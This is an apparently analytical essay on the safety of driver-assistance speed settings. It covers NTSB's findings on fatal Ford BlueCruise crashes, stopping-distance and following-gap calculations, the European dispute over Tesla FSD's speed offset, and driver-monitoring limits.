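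In *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes* (Noble), Ford spokesperson Amy Mast replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and called alcohol impairment "a key factor in these incidents". She said Ford would seriously consider the recommendations. Ford added that how emergency braking and intelligent cruise control worked was not a factor in either crash, and that since version 1.4 drivers cannot use BlueCruise with emergency braking off. Both cars ran version 1.0, but their emergency braking was on, so the option to turn it off did not contribute to the crashes.

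Ford is right that its system had not malfunctioned, and NTSB agrees that the drivers' condition was the main cause. Alcohol explains less about the San Antonio crash, where the impaired person was in the stationary Honda and police saw no sign of intoxication in the Ford's driver. NTSB criticizes the system's design, which permits 72 mph in a 45 mph zone even when everything works as intended.

### Hazards with nothing broken

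Under ISO 21448, which covers cases like these, engineers look for an insufficiency in the design and for a triggering condition, meaning the circumstances in which that insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour. The insufficiency in Ford's cruise control is that, by design, it does not slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. The triggering condition is therefore a stationary vehicle ahead while the car is above that speed, and a setting can make the car travel that fast.

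The speed limit on the San Antonio highway was 70 mph, so a driver could have exceeded the 65 mph threshold without setting any offset. In Philadelphia, a car at the limit would have been 20 mph below the threshold, but the driver chose a speed above it. NTSB describes the threshold but does not include it among its findings on either crash. Even below 65 mph, the cruise control still has to recognise the object as a hazard, which it might not have done on a dark road.

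For the invented car with the same design, engineers can calculate the speed limits at which each setting creates the hazard. Calm exceeds 65 mph only on roads with a limit above 65. Normal, with its 10 per cent offset, exceeds it when the limit is 60, and Fast when the limit is 55. A manufacturer that tested stopped-car behaviour only at the speed limit would find nothing wrong on a 55 mph road, but a customer using Fast would be driving there at 71.5 mph, and the cruise control would not respond to a stopped car.

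Other functions have their own limits. The speeds below, which NTSB reports, apply to the 2022 Mach-E unless the table states otherwise.

| Function, test or rule | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| Fastest rating test of emergency braking against a stopped car when Ford built these cars | 49.7 mph |
| Emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists | 50 mph |
| Future US rule: emergency braking must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead | 62 mph |
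| Cruise control slows for stationary vehicles | 65 mph |
| Hands-free BlueCruise | 80 mph |
| Future US rule: emergency braking must at least activate for a vehicle ahead | 90.1 mph |
| Hands-required BlueCruise | 113 mph |

Drivers could set BlueCruise to as much as 113 mph, far above the range of every protective function and test in the table. NTSB called this ceiling "clearly excessive", although it played no part in either crash. Ford told Noble that drivers can't use BlueCruise above 80 mph. According to NTSB, 80 mph is the limit only for hands-free driving, and above it the car switches to the hands-required mode. Ford and NTSB may be using the name "BlueCruise" to cover different modes.

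A function can still work past its limit, but less effectively. The future American rule, which applies to most new cars from September 2029, requires emergency braking to prevent the crash at speeds up to 62 mph. From there to 90.1 mph, the braking only has to activate, with no required reduction in speed. NTSB calculated that a car at 62 mph, braking as hard as its tyres allow, must start at least 146 feet before the obstacle to stop in time. A car at 74 mph that starts braking at the same point hits at about 39 mph. By the same reasoning, the invented car in Fast would hit at nearly 60 mph. Braking still helps in Fast, but a safety case can't credit it with preventing the crash.

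Engineers can list the speeds at which each protective function works and the speeds at which it has been tested. They then calculate the highest speed that each profile can command on each type of road and compare it with those ranges. Any profile that exceeds a function's range needs another safeguard or a lower maximum speed.

### What the following gap leaves for the driver

A moving vehicle ahead gives more room than a stationary one, because it also travels some distance while it stops. If both cars start at the same speed *v* and brake equally hard, their braking distances are the same. The rear car covers only an extra *v* × *t* during its delay of *t* seconds, and a gap of *h* seconds gives it *v* × *h* to do so. It avoids a crash if

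*v* × *h* ≥ *v* × *t*

and the speed cancels, which leaves *h* ≥ *t*. This is why the driver has to start braking within the gap time, whatever the speed.

If the invented car's software fails to respond in Calm, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react has half a second to spare. In Normal, the driver has no margin. In Fast, the car hits the one ahead while travelling about 23 mph faster than it. Even an attentive driver typically can't respond within Fast's 1.0-second gap, so the safety claim for this hazard in Fast has to rest on the software and on emergency braking.

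Cars don't all brake equally hard. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model that researchers at the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye published in 2017, includes a more general formula for the minimum safe distance:

*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)² / (2*b*₁) − *v*₂² / (2*b*₂)

The rear car's speed is *v*₁ and the front car's is *v*₂. The rear car's response time is *ρ*, and *a* is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car can be relied on to brake at *b*₁ or harder, and the front car might brake as hard as *b*₂. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it starts braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. If both cars travel at the same speed *v* and brake equally hard, and the rear car does not accelerate, the formula reduces to the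 simple rule, *d* = *v* × *ρ*.

Suppose the invented car can brake at only 6 m/s² on worn tyres, and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². If both start at the same speed, *v* metres per second, and the rear car does not accelerate, the gap needed is *ρ* + *v*/48 seconds.

| | Calm | Normal | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap that the profile keeps | 2.0 s | 1.5 s | 1.0 s |
| Gap needed if the software responds in 0.5 s | 1.1 s | 1.2 s | 1.3 s |
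| Gap needed if the driver responds in 1.5 s | 2.1 s | 2.2 s | 2.3 s |

When the car ahead brakes harder than the car behind, speed no longer cancels out of the calculation, and a faster car needs a longer gap. Fast needs the longest gap of the three settings but keeps the shortest, so even software that responds in half a second can't avoid a crash. Calm's 2.0-second gap is also slightly too short when the driver has to respond.

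The answer depends heavily on the values the engineers choose. Fast would count as safe with the same software if they assumed that both cars could brake at 8 m/s². The formula also assumes that the car ahead slows by braking, but a car that hits something stops much more abruptly. The software's actual delay may also be longer than half a second. Experiments that Wang and Zhou review found delayed responses in commercial cruise control. In one of them, researchers fitted models to seven production systems and found all seven unstable in a line of traffic, meaning that each following car tends to amplify the braking of the one ahead. A manufacturer has to measure its own system's delay in each profile before it can use the formula.

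### Interactions between settings

Engineers would miss the mismatch between speed and gap in Fast if they analysed each setting separately with the others at their defaults. At 65 mph, software that responds in half a second would need a gap of 1.1 seconds, so the 1.0-second gap would look only slightly too short. Speed, gap, lane changes and the emergency-braking switch make six pairs, few enough for engineers to check by hand.

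The switch for emergency braking shows why pairs of settings matter. If cruise control fails to respond to a braking car in Calm, either the driver or emergency braking may still prevent a crash, so turning emergency braking off still leaves the driver as a safeguard. In Fast, the driver usually reacts too late, so turning it off usually leaves no safeguard.

A setting can also amplify a software error, since its percentage offset multiplies any error in the detected speed limit. According to *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026), maps often lack temporary speed limits, and many assistance systems don't adapt to them. Ford's map still gave 55 mph for the Philadelphia work zone, although the camera's reading of a sign takes precedence over the map. If the invented car missed the signs and used that map, it would drive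 at 55 mph in Calm, 10 mph over the real limit, and at 71.5 mph in Fast, almost exactly the speed of the Ford that crashed there.

Speed may also affect how closely the driver watches the road. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) reports that, in naturalistic driving, glances at the car's interior get shorter as speed rises and longer when lane centring is on. This would mean that drivers partly compensate for higher speed, but that lane centring counteracts this.

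The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, found a less reassuring pattern in data from nearly 600,000 trips. On freeways and similar roads, the share of driving time that people spent handling a phone rose by 12 per cent for every 5 mph over the limit (IIHS, *Drivers use their cellphones more when speeding, telematics data show*, 2026). If that trend held for the invented car, drivers in Fast would handle their phones over 50 per cent more than drivers in Calm.

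The two results are compatible, because one concerns the length of each glance and the other the total time with a phone in hand. But the IIHS data can't show that speed causes phone use. People who take risks may do both, in which case a slower profile would not make them put the phone down. The cause matters less for the hazard analysis, because if the people who choose Fast are also less attentive, for whatever reason, the manufacturer can't use average drivers' response times to rate that profile's controllability.

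### From single events to crash rates

Stopping distances show what happens once a hazard has arisen, but not how many crashes to expect. The best-known statistical estimate is the power model, in which the number of crashes changes with the ratio of the speeds:

crashes after / crashes before = (new speed / old speed)ⁿ

The traditional exponent *n* for fatal crashes is 4. With that exponent, driving 10 per cent faster than Calm, as Normal does, raises fatal crashes by 46 per cent, and driving 30 per cent faster, as Fast does, multiplies them by 2.9. *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) combined studies that relied mostly on data from after 2000 and found that the model still fits very well. Earlier analyses found higher exponents on motorways and rural roads than in towns. An exponent of 5.5 would raise the factor for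 Fast to 4.2.

Elvik and colleagues found that the relationship is the same for individual drivers as for the average speed of traffic on a road, which weakens the common objection that the model is of little use for one car. A more serious problem is that the model follows a smooth curve based on ordinary traffic. If a car's cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles above 65 mph, its risk jumps at that speed, and no exponent can reproduce the jump. The Fast setting also shortens the gap and makes the car change lanes by itself, and the formula includes neither. But software that brakes sooner than a person might reduce the effect of speed on some crashes.

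The power model is therefore more useful as a check than as a prediction. If a manufacturer's analysis puts Fast at the same risk as Calm, its engineers should be able to explain what offsets the roughly threefold difference the model predicts.

How much speed the automation adds depends on how people would have driven without it. For *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering* (2022), Monfort, Reagan and colleagues lent 40 drivers from the Boston area a Volvo or a Range Rover for about four weeks. In free-flowing traffic, the likelihood of speeding was 95 per cent with adaptive cruise control on and 77 per cent in manual driving. Adding lane centring made little difference (96 per cent).

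IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021) reports that speeding drivers in 55 mph zones averaged about 8 mph over the limit without the assistance and a little more than 1 mph faster with it. Using a common formula, IIHS concluded that this increase alone would raise the risk of a fatal crash by about 10 per cent, which at those speeds corresponds to an exponent of between 5 and 6 in the power model. The study did not look at actual crashes. IIHS also noted that adaptive cruise control at its default settings keeps a longer gap than most people do and responds sooner and more gently when the car ahead slows.

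More recent work supports the same conclusion. Gershon, Noonan and Lenneman (2025), in *The Impact of Electrification and Partial Automation on Driver Speeding Behavior*, followed 24 drivers of Teslas and Cadillacs over about 38,000 miles. With partial automation on, the drivers sped for significantly longer and by slightly more than when driving manually. Both samples are small, and drivers choose when to turn the system on, so where and when they use it may explain some of the difference.

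IIHS suggests that the controls may partly explain the larger excess, because each press of a button changed the set speed by 5 mph in the cars that Monfort and colleagues tested. If that is right, the hazard analysis should cover even the size of the steps in a menu. The larger excess also means that a manufacturer can't assume that a driver in Fast would have driven at the same speed without that setting.

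### The risk of driving slower than traffic

The usual defence of a speed offset is that driving slower than surrounding traffic is also dangerous. There is some support for this. Elvik (2014), in *Speed and road safety*, reviewed studies of speed variation and found that a wider spread of speeds on a road goes with more crashes. But the relationship could not yet be expressed in a formula, so this risk is harder to weigh against the others.

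Suppose the lane next to the invented car holds 15 vehicles per mile, travelling at 80 mph. In Calm, at 65 mph, 225 of them pass the car every hour. In Fast, at 84.5 mph, the car passes about 68 an hour. Each pass is a chance for someone to change lanes at the wrong moment, so in this traffic Fast has fewer potential conflicts than Calm. If the traffic is doing 65 mph instead, the car passes no vehicles in Calm and about 290 an hour in Fast.

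Conflicts with faster traffic are usually milder than the stationary-vehicle hazard. A driver travelling at 80 mph who comes up behind the invented car in Calm is closing at only 15 mph. With a response time of 1.5 seconds and the same brakes, the gap shrinks by only about 13 metres before the two speeds match. An inattentive driver may still hit the car, but far less violently than either Ford hit the stopped vehicle ahead of it.

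The argument therefore supports an offset only for matching the speed of the surrounding traffic, and it doesn't apply on an empty road. In San Antonio traffic was sparse, and the driver who swerved around the Honda just before the crash estimated her speed at 65 to 70 mph. Engineers can account for this by rating each profile in at least two kinds of traffic, one moving at the limit and one moving well above it. Calm may carry the greater risk of being hit from behind in the faster traffic, but Fast carries the greater risk of hitting a stationary vehicle in both kinds.

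## Deciding which settings to offer, with what limits and defaults

Once a manufacturer has sized the hazards of each profile, it has to decide whether to offer the profile at all and, if so, with what restrictions. It has seven main options, from strongest to weakest:

1. Leave the setting out.
2. Cap its range.
3. Allow it only on suitable roads and never in work zones.
4. Require emergency braking to stay on.
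5. Reset it at every start.
6. Ask the driver to confirm it.
7. Warn the driver.

A safeguard is strong if it still works when the driver is careless or in a hurry. Leaving out a setting works regardless of who is driving, while a warning helps only if the driver notices it and acts on it. Weaker safeguards restrict customers less, and a manufacturer can combine several.

### Leaving a setting out

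If the invented car had no Fast profile, its safety case would need no evidence about driving at 84.5 mph or following with a 1.0-second gap. The radar could also meet a lower standard, because the fault that requires level B in Fast requires only level A in Normal.

The usual objection to removing Fast is that people who want to drive fast will do so anyway. They may switch the system off, or hold down the accelerator while it is on. With an exponent of 4, the power model estimates that fatal crashes are 2.9 times as frequent in Fast as in Calm, and 1.5 times as frequent in Normal as in Calm. For a rough calculation, suppose that driving manually at 84.5 mph is 50% more dangerous than driving in Fast, and that everyone who doesn't drive manually accepts Normal. Removing Fast would then reduce fatal crashes unless about half of its users, or more, drove manually. The 50% figure is an assumption,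 so a manufacturer would need its own data on what former users do.

In early 2022, Tesla withdrew a selectable "rolling stop" function from a test version of FSD. The function let the car pass through an all-way stop, where traffic from every direction must stop, without coming to a halt. It operated only if the driver had selected a profile that included it, the car was travelling below 5.6 mph, and every road into the junction had a detected speed limit of 30 mph or less. Visibility also had to be sufficient, and the software had to have detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise, the car stopped normally.

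After meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function with an over-the-air software update. Tesla knew of no related crashes or injuries. So in the United States, a behaviour can lead to a safety recall even if the manufacturer has limited it tightly and nobody is known to have been hurt.

Speed offsets also let a car break traffic law, but Tesla has kept some of them. In a 2023 recall, it removed offsets set as a fixed number of miles per hour and kept those set as a percentage, according to the recall document NHTSA published. One possible reason offsets were treated differently from rolling stops is that ordinary cruise control has always let drivers exceed the speed limit, whereas rolling through stop signs was a new feature. The 2022 recall is therefore a weaker precedent against speed offsets than it first appears.

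### Capping the range

A cap keeps a setting but removes its extreme values. The hard part is choosing the number.

After the two fatal Ford crashes, NTSB (2026) recommended that Ford give BlueCruise "appropriate speed tolerances" in new vehicles, taking into account the system's capabilities, the traffic and the complexity of the highway. It also asked the US transport department for guidelines that set maximum speeds according to "overall system capabilities". Neither recommendation includes a figure, so manufacturers have to work out their own limits.

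One way is to decide how long a driver should have to respond and calculate the speed from that. Rearranging the stopping-distance formula gives

*v* = *a* × (√(*t*² + 2*d*/*a*) − *t*)

where *d* is how far ahead the driver can see, *t* the response time and *a* the deceleration. Take a view of 160 metres and braking at 7 m/s², as in the earlier table. A driver with 2.5 seconds to respond can stop from at most 74 mph, which is 13 per cent over the 65 mph limit. If the manufacturer allows only 2.0 seconds, the maximum is 79 mph, or 22 per cent over. Fast's 30 per cent leaves about 1.5 seconds.

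This method gives the manufacturer a reason for its cap that others can dispute, but it covers only what an attentive driver can do. If the invented car's cruise control does not respond to stopped vehicles when the car is above the speed limit, NTSB's advice, strictly applied, rules out any offset on this road. To offer one, the manufacturer would first have to make the car respond to stopped vehicles at 74 mph.

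The following gap needs a minimum too. Under the earlier assumptions about worn tyres and hard braking ahead, software that responds in half a second needs a gap of about 1.2 seconds at 74 mph, so Fast's 1.0-second gap is too short.

The choice between a percentage and a fixed margin matters most in towns. An offset of 15 mph is 23 per cent over the limit on a 65 mph road but 60 per cent on a 25 mph street. In the power model, with an exponent of 4, the offset multiplies fatal crashes by 2.3 on the first road and 6.6 on the second. The same percentage offset would raise the risk by the same factor on both.

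### Restricting where a setting works and what must stay on

A manufacturer could allow Fast only on divided highways and switch it off in work zones. This would remove the offset from streets with pedestrians and from work zones like the one in Philadelphia.

The weakness is that the car has to recognise where it is, and Ford's map did not have that work zone's lower limit. A cautious design would withdraw the offset whenever the software has low confidence in the road type or the speed limit, so that a missing sign reduces the car's speed rather than its safety margin. But on poorly signed roads the car might keep slowing down for no reason the driver can see, which could surprise the traffic behind. This design also can't help when the software gets the road type or limit wrong with high confidence.

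In Europe, UNECE's Regulation 171 bars a system from assisting above the highest speed limit in the country, which restricts a speed offset more on motorways than on slower roads. The Finnish transport regulator, Traficom (2026), explains that Tesla's system therefore could not exceed 120 km/h on Finnish motorways. But with the original 50 per cent offset, a driver could also set a maximum of 120 km/h on an 80 km/h road. Typical Finnish highways have limits of 60 to 100 km/h, with bends and hills that can block the view.

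| Speed on an 80 km/h road | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| 80 km/h (no offset) | 69 m |
| 88 km/h (10 per cent) | 79 m |
| 120 km/h (50 per cent) | 129 m |

The table uses the same 1.5-second response and dry-road braking as before. Tesla's software adapts its speed to the situation, so a car with a 50 per cent offset would not always drive at 120 km/h. Even so, the national maximum restricted the offset on motorways, which have no oncoming traffic or pedestrians, but barely restricted it on two-way roads.

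Requiring emergency braking to stay on is almost no burden for most drivers. It also prevents them from using Fast with emergency braking off, a combination that usually leaves no safeguard if the cruise control fails to respond. The NTSB recommended that Ford make this a condition of using BlueCruise in new vehicles, although Ford says it already does. The main objection is that emergency braking sometimes activates when there is no hazard, and a driver who switches it off for that reason would also lose the driver assistance. That seems acceptable, since the driver could still drive manually.

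For Fast this requirement is necessary but insufficient, because a manufacturer can't count on emergency braking to prevent a crash at 84.5 mph.

### Resets, confirmations and warnings

A reset returns the setting to its safest value each time the car starts. It mainly helps drivers who forget what they chose and people who share a car. If someone wants Fast for one trip in five but never changes it back, a reset would cut their use of Fast from every trip to one in five. It would not affect someone who selects Fast every morning, or who selects it on the highway and then drives through a village on the same trip.

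UNECE requires the system to be off each time the car starts, but the car could still restore a stored settings profile as soon as the driver switches the system on.

A confirmation message can explain a risk that a profile's name doesn't. Before enabling Fast, the invented car might display a warning that if the car ahead brakes hard and the software fails, the driver will probably not have time to stop. The driver should see this while parked, since reading it while driving would be distracting. People also tend to stop reading messages they see often. A confirmation gives the manufacturer a record that the driver agreed, but that record affects liability after a crash more than the likelihood of a crash.

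Asking the driver again at each change of speed limit would be a stronger safeguard than asking once per trip, because the driver would decide while seeing the new road. UNECE permits a feature that lets the driver accept or reject a change in maximum speed before it takes effect.

Warnings are the weakest option for a setting like Fast because the driver has already chosen the behaviour that triggers them. UNECE requires a visual signal when the car exceeds the detected limit. Unless the gap setting is displayed continuously, the car must also tell the driver on first use in each trip that the gap is under 2 seconds. A driver using Fast would see both warnings on nearly every trip and learn nothing new. A higher threshold could miss Fast entirely. According to NHTSA's document, Tesla's 2023 recall added a glow behind the speed-limit icon, but only when the set speed is more than 50 per cent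 over the limit, so Fast, at 30 per cent over, would never trigger it.

For the invented car, a defensible replacement for Fast might have an offset of 13 per cent and a gap of 1.2 seconds. It would work only on divided highways outside work zones, with emergency braking on, and the car would return to Calm at each start. A manufacturer that keeps the 30 per cent offset and 1.0-second gap has to show that the software almost never fails to respond, because the driver usually can't compensate when it does.

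### The European dispute over Tesla's speed offset

On 10 April 2026, after a long test programme, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's FSD Supervised for the Netherlands. The approved version let the driver set a Speed Offset of up to 50 per cent above the detected speed limit.

It also had a second speed function, Contextual Max Speed, which became part of the dispute. Traficom says this function adapts the car's speed to other traffic when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. That is nearly the opposite of the cautious design for work zones, because the car responds to uncertainty by matching the speed of other drivers, who may be speeding.

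RDW granted the approval under a European Union procedure for technology that doesn't fit existing rules. Other member states may recognise such an approval at once or wait for a vote in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, where they all have a seat. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium were among the first to recognise RDW's approval.

According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2026), the Swedish Transport Administration wrote to the committee on 30 April that "allowing automated systems to systematically exceed legal speed limits" could undermine both the law and the safety benefits of automation. It recommended voting against Tesla's system unless the company removed the feature. A spokesperson confirmed in June that this was still its position. The separate agency that casts Sweden's vote said it had not yet decided.

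An Estonian official told Reuters that speeding was still a concern, but that the country had approved the system because the driver remains ultimately responsible. A spokesperson for Denmark's road authority said that the driver's responsibility includes keeping to speed limits.

In September the European Transport Safety Council, a Brussels-based road-safety group, raised a legal objection in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) and called on the European Commission and member states to reject both Speed Offset and Contextual Max Speed.

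### Whether the offset breaches UN Regulation 171

UNECE Regulation 171, in the text that took effect in September 2024, lets the driver set a maximum speed above the speed limit, and the car may drive up to it, within the national maximum. But the system "shall not enable the driver to set a default offset" that would put the car's maximum speed above the detected limit. When the car detects a new limit below its current maximum, it must also reduce that maximum to the new limit.

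A driver on an 80 km/h road could set a maximum speed of 90 km/h. On reaching a 50 km/h zone, the car would have to slow to 50 km/h, and a driver who wanted 55 km/h would have to request it. With an offset of 10 per cent above the limit, the car would slow from 88 km/h to 55 km/h without a new request.

Tesla's Dutch manual defines Speed Offset as a "fixed percentage offset above the currently detected speed limit", which looks very much like what the regulation prohibits. The text allows "technically reasonable tolerances" for things like an inaccurate speedometer, but a margin of 50 per cent is far too large to be one. The Council's claim is strong on the wording of the 2024 text.

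One of RDW's two possible answers is to treat the offset as another way for the driver to set a maximum speed, which the regulation permits. But the driver sets an offset once and the maximum then changes with every speed-limit sign, so under this reading the ban on default offsets would prohibit almost nothing.

The better answer is that the approval included exemptions. Traficom explains that the EU procedure allows technology that conflicts with current requirements if the applicant shows at least equivalent safety. A conflict with Regulation 171 would therefore not make the approval unlawful if the exemptions cover the offset. Traficom names hands-free driving and the contextual speed setting as departures from current law and mentions further individual exemptions. It discusses the offset separately and compares it with what cruise control already permits.

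RDW's published statements do not settle whether an exemption covers the offset. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* concludes that the system "meets the applicable requirements" but does not mention the offset. If an exemption does cover it, the dispute is about evidence. In the power model, a 50 per cent increase in speed multiplies fatal crashes by about five, so Tesla would have to show either that drivers rarely use that margin or that other features of the system compensate for the added risk.

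### Arguments for and against a speed offset

Carmakers had defended driver choice while UNECE's working group was still drafting the regulation. At a September 2023 meeting, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS* (2023), their international association argued that only the driver could decide on speed in some situations, citing wrongly detected limits, poor infrastructure, traffic flow and speedometer error. According to Traficom, Tesla similarly says that a car driving strictly at the limit could disrupt traffic when others do not comply. Many drivers would probably agree. In his Electrek article, Lambert wrote that nobody wants a car "doing exactly 50 in a 50 zone" while the traffic around it is moving at 60.

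Research supports the argument about traffic flow. At the 2023 meeting, a scientist from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre presented findings that a wide spread of speeds on the same road leads to more crashes. He concluded that managing the speed of all vehicles is more effective than managing only some. If a few cars obey the limit and everyone else drives 10 per cent faster, those few add to the spread.

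The argument about wrongly detected speed limits is less convincing as a reason to offer a standing offset. If the car reads an 80 km/h sign as 60, the driver needs an offset of 33 per cent to reach the real limit, but that offset would then also apply wherever the car reads the sign correctly. Letting the driver set a maximum speed for that stretch alone would solve the problem, and Regulation 171 already allows this.

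Tesla's other defence, as InsideEVs reports it, is that the driver is in control and can take over at any time. This is relevant to who is responsible for a speeding offence or a crash, but it doesn't shorten the car's stopping distance. Some drivers who use an offset would also have driven more slowly without it. In the American study by Monfort and colleagues, drivers were more likely to speed with adaptive cruise control than without it.

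The best argument against an offset is the Swedish one, that it makes speeding systematic. A driver who selects an offset decides once, and the car then exceeds the limit on roads the driver has not yet seen, whereas someone speeding manually has to keep doing it and can judge each road as it comes. Jukka Juhola, a senior specialist at Traficom, pointed out that speeding is already very common in Finland and could become very common with this system too.

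The European Transport Safety Council would rather have the system enforce the detected speed limit and let the driver exceed it by pressing the accelerator. This has its own hazard, since Tesla warns that its system may fail to brake while the driver is pressing the pedal. But a driver who has to hold down a pedal to speed is probably more aware of speeding than one who chose a percentage over the limit in advance.

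On balance, the traffic-flow argument supports a small offset when surrounding traffic is moving above the speed limit. It can't justify an offset of 50 per cent, because traffic rarely moves that far above the limit. Nor does it justify any offset on an empty road.

### The November change and the pending vote

Germany's position turned the dispute into a negotiation over the size of the offset. *Germany Reaches an Agreement with Tesla and Plans to Approve FSD Soon* (Herger, 2026) reports that the country's transport ministry announced an agreement with Tesla in early October. The ministry would accept an offset of up to 10 per cent if Tesla also changed the product's name. The transport minister then backed rapid EU-wide approval, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026).

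On 3 November RDW announced that it had approved a set of changes at Tesla's request, as Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports. A fuller account in Chinese, 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), lists them:

- The highest offset falls from 50 to 10 per cent.
- The offset resets to zero each time the car starts.
- Other speed-related functions are off by default.
- The name becomes Tesla Assisted Driving.

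The third item presumably includes Contextual Max Speed, which would mean that drivers can still turn it on. RDW found that the changes would not harm how the system works or drives, and it left the approval document unchanged. This makes sense if the original evidence did cover a 50 per cent offset, because a smaller offset falls within the same range.

Of the seven design options, Tesla had now used two, a lower cap and a reset. The cap matters more because, in the power model, the highest setting a driver can choose now multiplies fatal crashes by just under one and a half, down from about five. The 10 per cent cap looks like a negotiated figure, though it is not far from the 13 per cent that a 2.5-second response time gave for the invented car.

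The change weakens the legal objection but does not remove it. A driver who has to select the offset again on every trip has arguably not set a "default". But within a trip, the car still applies the margin to each new limit, whereas Regulation 171 requires it to slow to the limit itself. A cap of 10 per cent also does not meet the Swedish Transport Administration's condition, which was to remove the feature.

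Finland had recognised the Dutch approval by 12 November (Vimal, 2026, *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system*). Approval for the whole EU requires votes from 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. The ten countries that had approved the system by early November, together with Finland, Germany and Italy, make 13, two short of the required number. Even reaching 13 would require every country that allowed the system at home to vote for it in the committee, and Estonia had not decided as of June.

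The committee had not voted by 5 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, reports that the draft agenda for 15 December is the first to list a possible vote, after two earlier discussions and two changes of date. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) also describes a vote that day as possible but not certain. Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, and Matta, in *Tesla FSD*, report that the European Commission still requires safety-related changes before EU-wide approval.

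If the committee rejects Tesla's system, the Dutch approval lapses after six months and the national approvals that depend on it end too, the Danish road authority told Reuters. If the committee authorises it, the Commission must propose amendments to Regulation 171, according to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the technology that the exemption covers. If that includes the speed offset, other carmakers could then offer one too.

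## Matching driver monitoring to the setting

A cap or a reset limits what a driver can select, but every available profile still relies on the driver watching the road. The faster the profile, the less time the driver can safely look away. A manufacturer can account for this by making driver monitoring stricter in faster profiles. The main European rules don't require this, and in the Ford cars that crashed in San Antonio and Philadelphia, the camera system allowed the same five-second glance at any speed.

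### From steering torque to lockouts

The simplest monitor is a sensor that measures the driver's twisting force, or torque, on the steering wheel. If the sensor registers none for a set time, the car treats this as a sign that the driver has let go and gives a warning. In Ford's hands-required mode, the first warning comes after 15 seconds. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024) notes that older European rules let a driver go a minute without touching the wheel before the system switched itself off. At 120 km/h, a car covers two kilometres in that time.

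Torque on the steering wheel is a poor measure of attention. A driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone, and the system can mistake a weight fixed to the wheel for a hand. Some systems also keep running with very little torque. In an earlier investigation of a crash in Williston, Florida, NTSB found that Tesla's Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected torque from the driver for a total of 25 seconds.

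A camera measures attention more directly. Software finds the driver's head and eyes in each image, estimates where the driver is looking, and assigns the gaze to a zone such as the windscreen, the instrument cluster or the centre screen. A timer runs while the gaze is in any zone that doesn't count as the road. A camera that tracks only the head will miss glances in which only the eyes move. Dark sunglasses, a hat or a hand at the top of the wheel can also stop the monitoring from working. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), part of Europe's new-car safety rating programme, requires the car to tell the driver within ten seconds if this happens.

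Once the timer passes its limit, the alerts escalate. After five seconds, the Ford Mach-E shows a message in the instrument cluster, and it also chimes unless the driver is already looking at the cluster. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel. Finally, it brakes to about 6 mph or to a standstill.

A lockout prevents the driver from switching the system back on after ignoring its warnings. UN Regulation 171 requires a lockout that lasts until the car is next started, but only for prolonged inattention. The manufacturer must apply it at least when the car has begun an automatic stop more than once because the driver did not respond.

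### How long a driver can look away

Suppose a stopped car comes into view just as the driver looks away, and the software doesn't respond to it. The driver has to look back, react and brake before reaching the stopped car. This gives

longest safe glance = (sight distance − braking distance) / speed − response time

The table uses the same 1.5-second response time as before. The braking deceleration is 7 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one.

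| Longest safe glance | Calm | Normal | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m of sight, dry road | 3.3 s | 2.5 s | 1.1 s |
| 160 m of sight, dry road | 1.9 s | 1.2 s | 0 s |
| 200 m of sight, wet road | 1.7 s | 0.8 s | None |

Fast is 30 per cent faster than Calm, but on a dry road with 200 metres of sight it gives the driver only a third as much time to glance away. Speed affects the formula in two ways, because a faster car needs more distance to brake and travels further during each second the driver looks away. On the wet road in Fast, the driver can't stop in time even without looking away.

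The formula describes a worst case in some respects, because few glances begin at the moment a hazard appears and the software usually brakes by itself. A glance longer than the limit therefore seldom leads to a crash, but while it lasts, the driver can't count as a safeguard in the safety case.

In other respects the formula gives limits that are too long. It uses a fixed response time, but Horrey and Wickens found slower responses after long glances. With a response time of 2.0 seconds, the limit on a dry road with 200 metres of sight falls to 2.8 seconds in Calm and 2.0 in Normal. The formula also covers only one glance at a time and assumes that a driver who looks at the road understands what is there.

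It also leaves out moving traffic, where even Calm's following gap leaves the driver only half a second to spare. No alert could enforce a limit that short, so monitoring does little to reduce that hazard.

Mütze, an automation specialist at the European Transport Safety Council, cites a 2006 study of everyday driving by Klauer and colleagues, in which glances of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. He concludes that assistance systems should warn after two seconds. Two seconds is close to the formula's result for Normal. Even Calm's limit may therefore be too long, though the study concerned driving in general rather than a car that usually brakes by itself.

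### What the rules depend on

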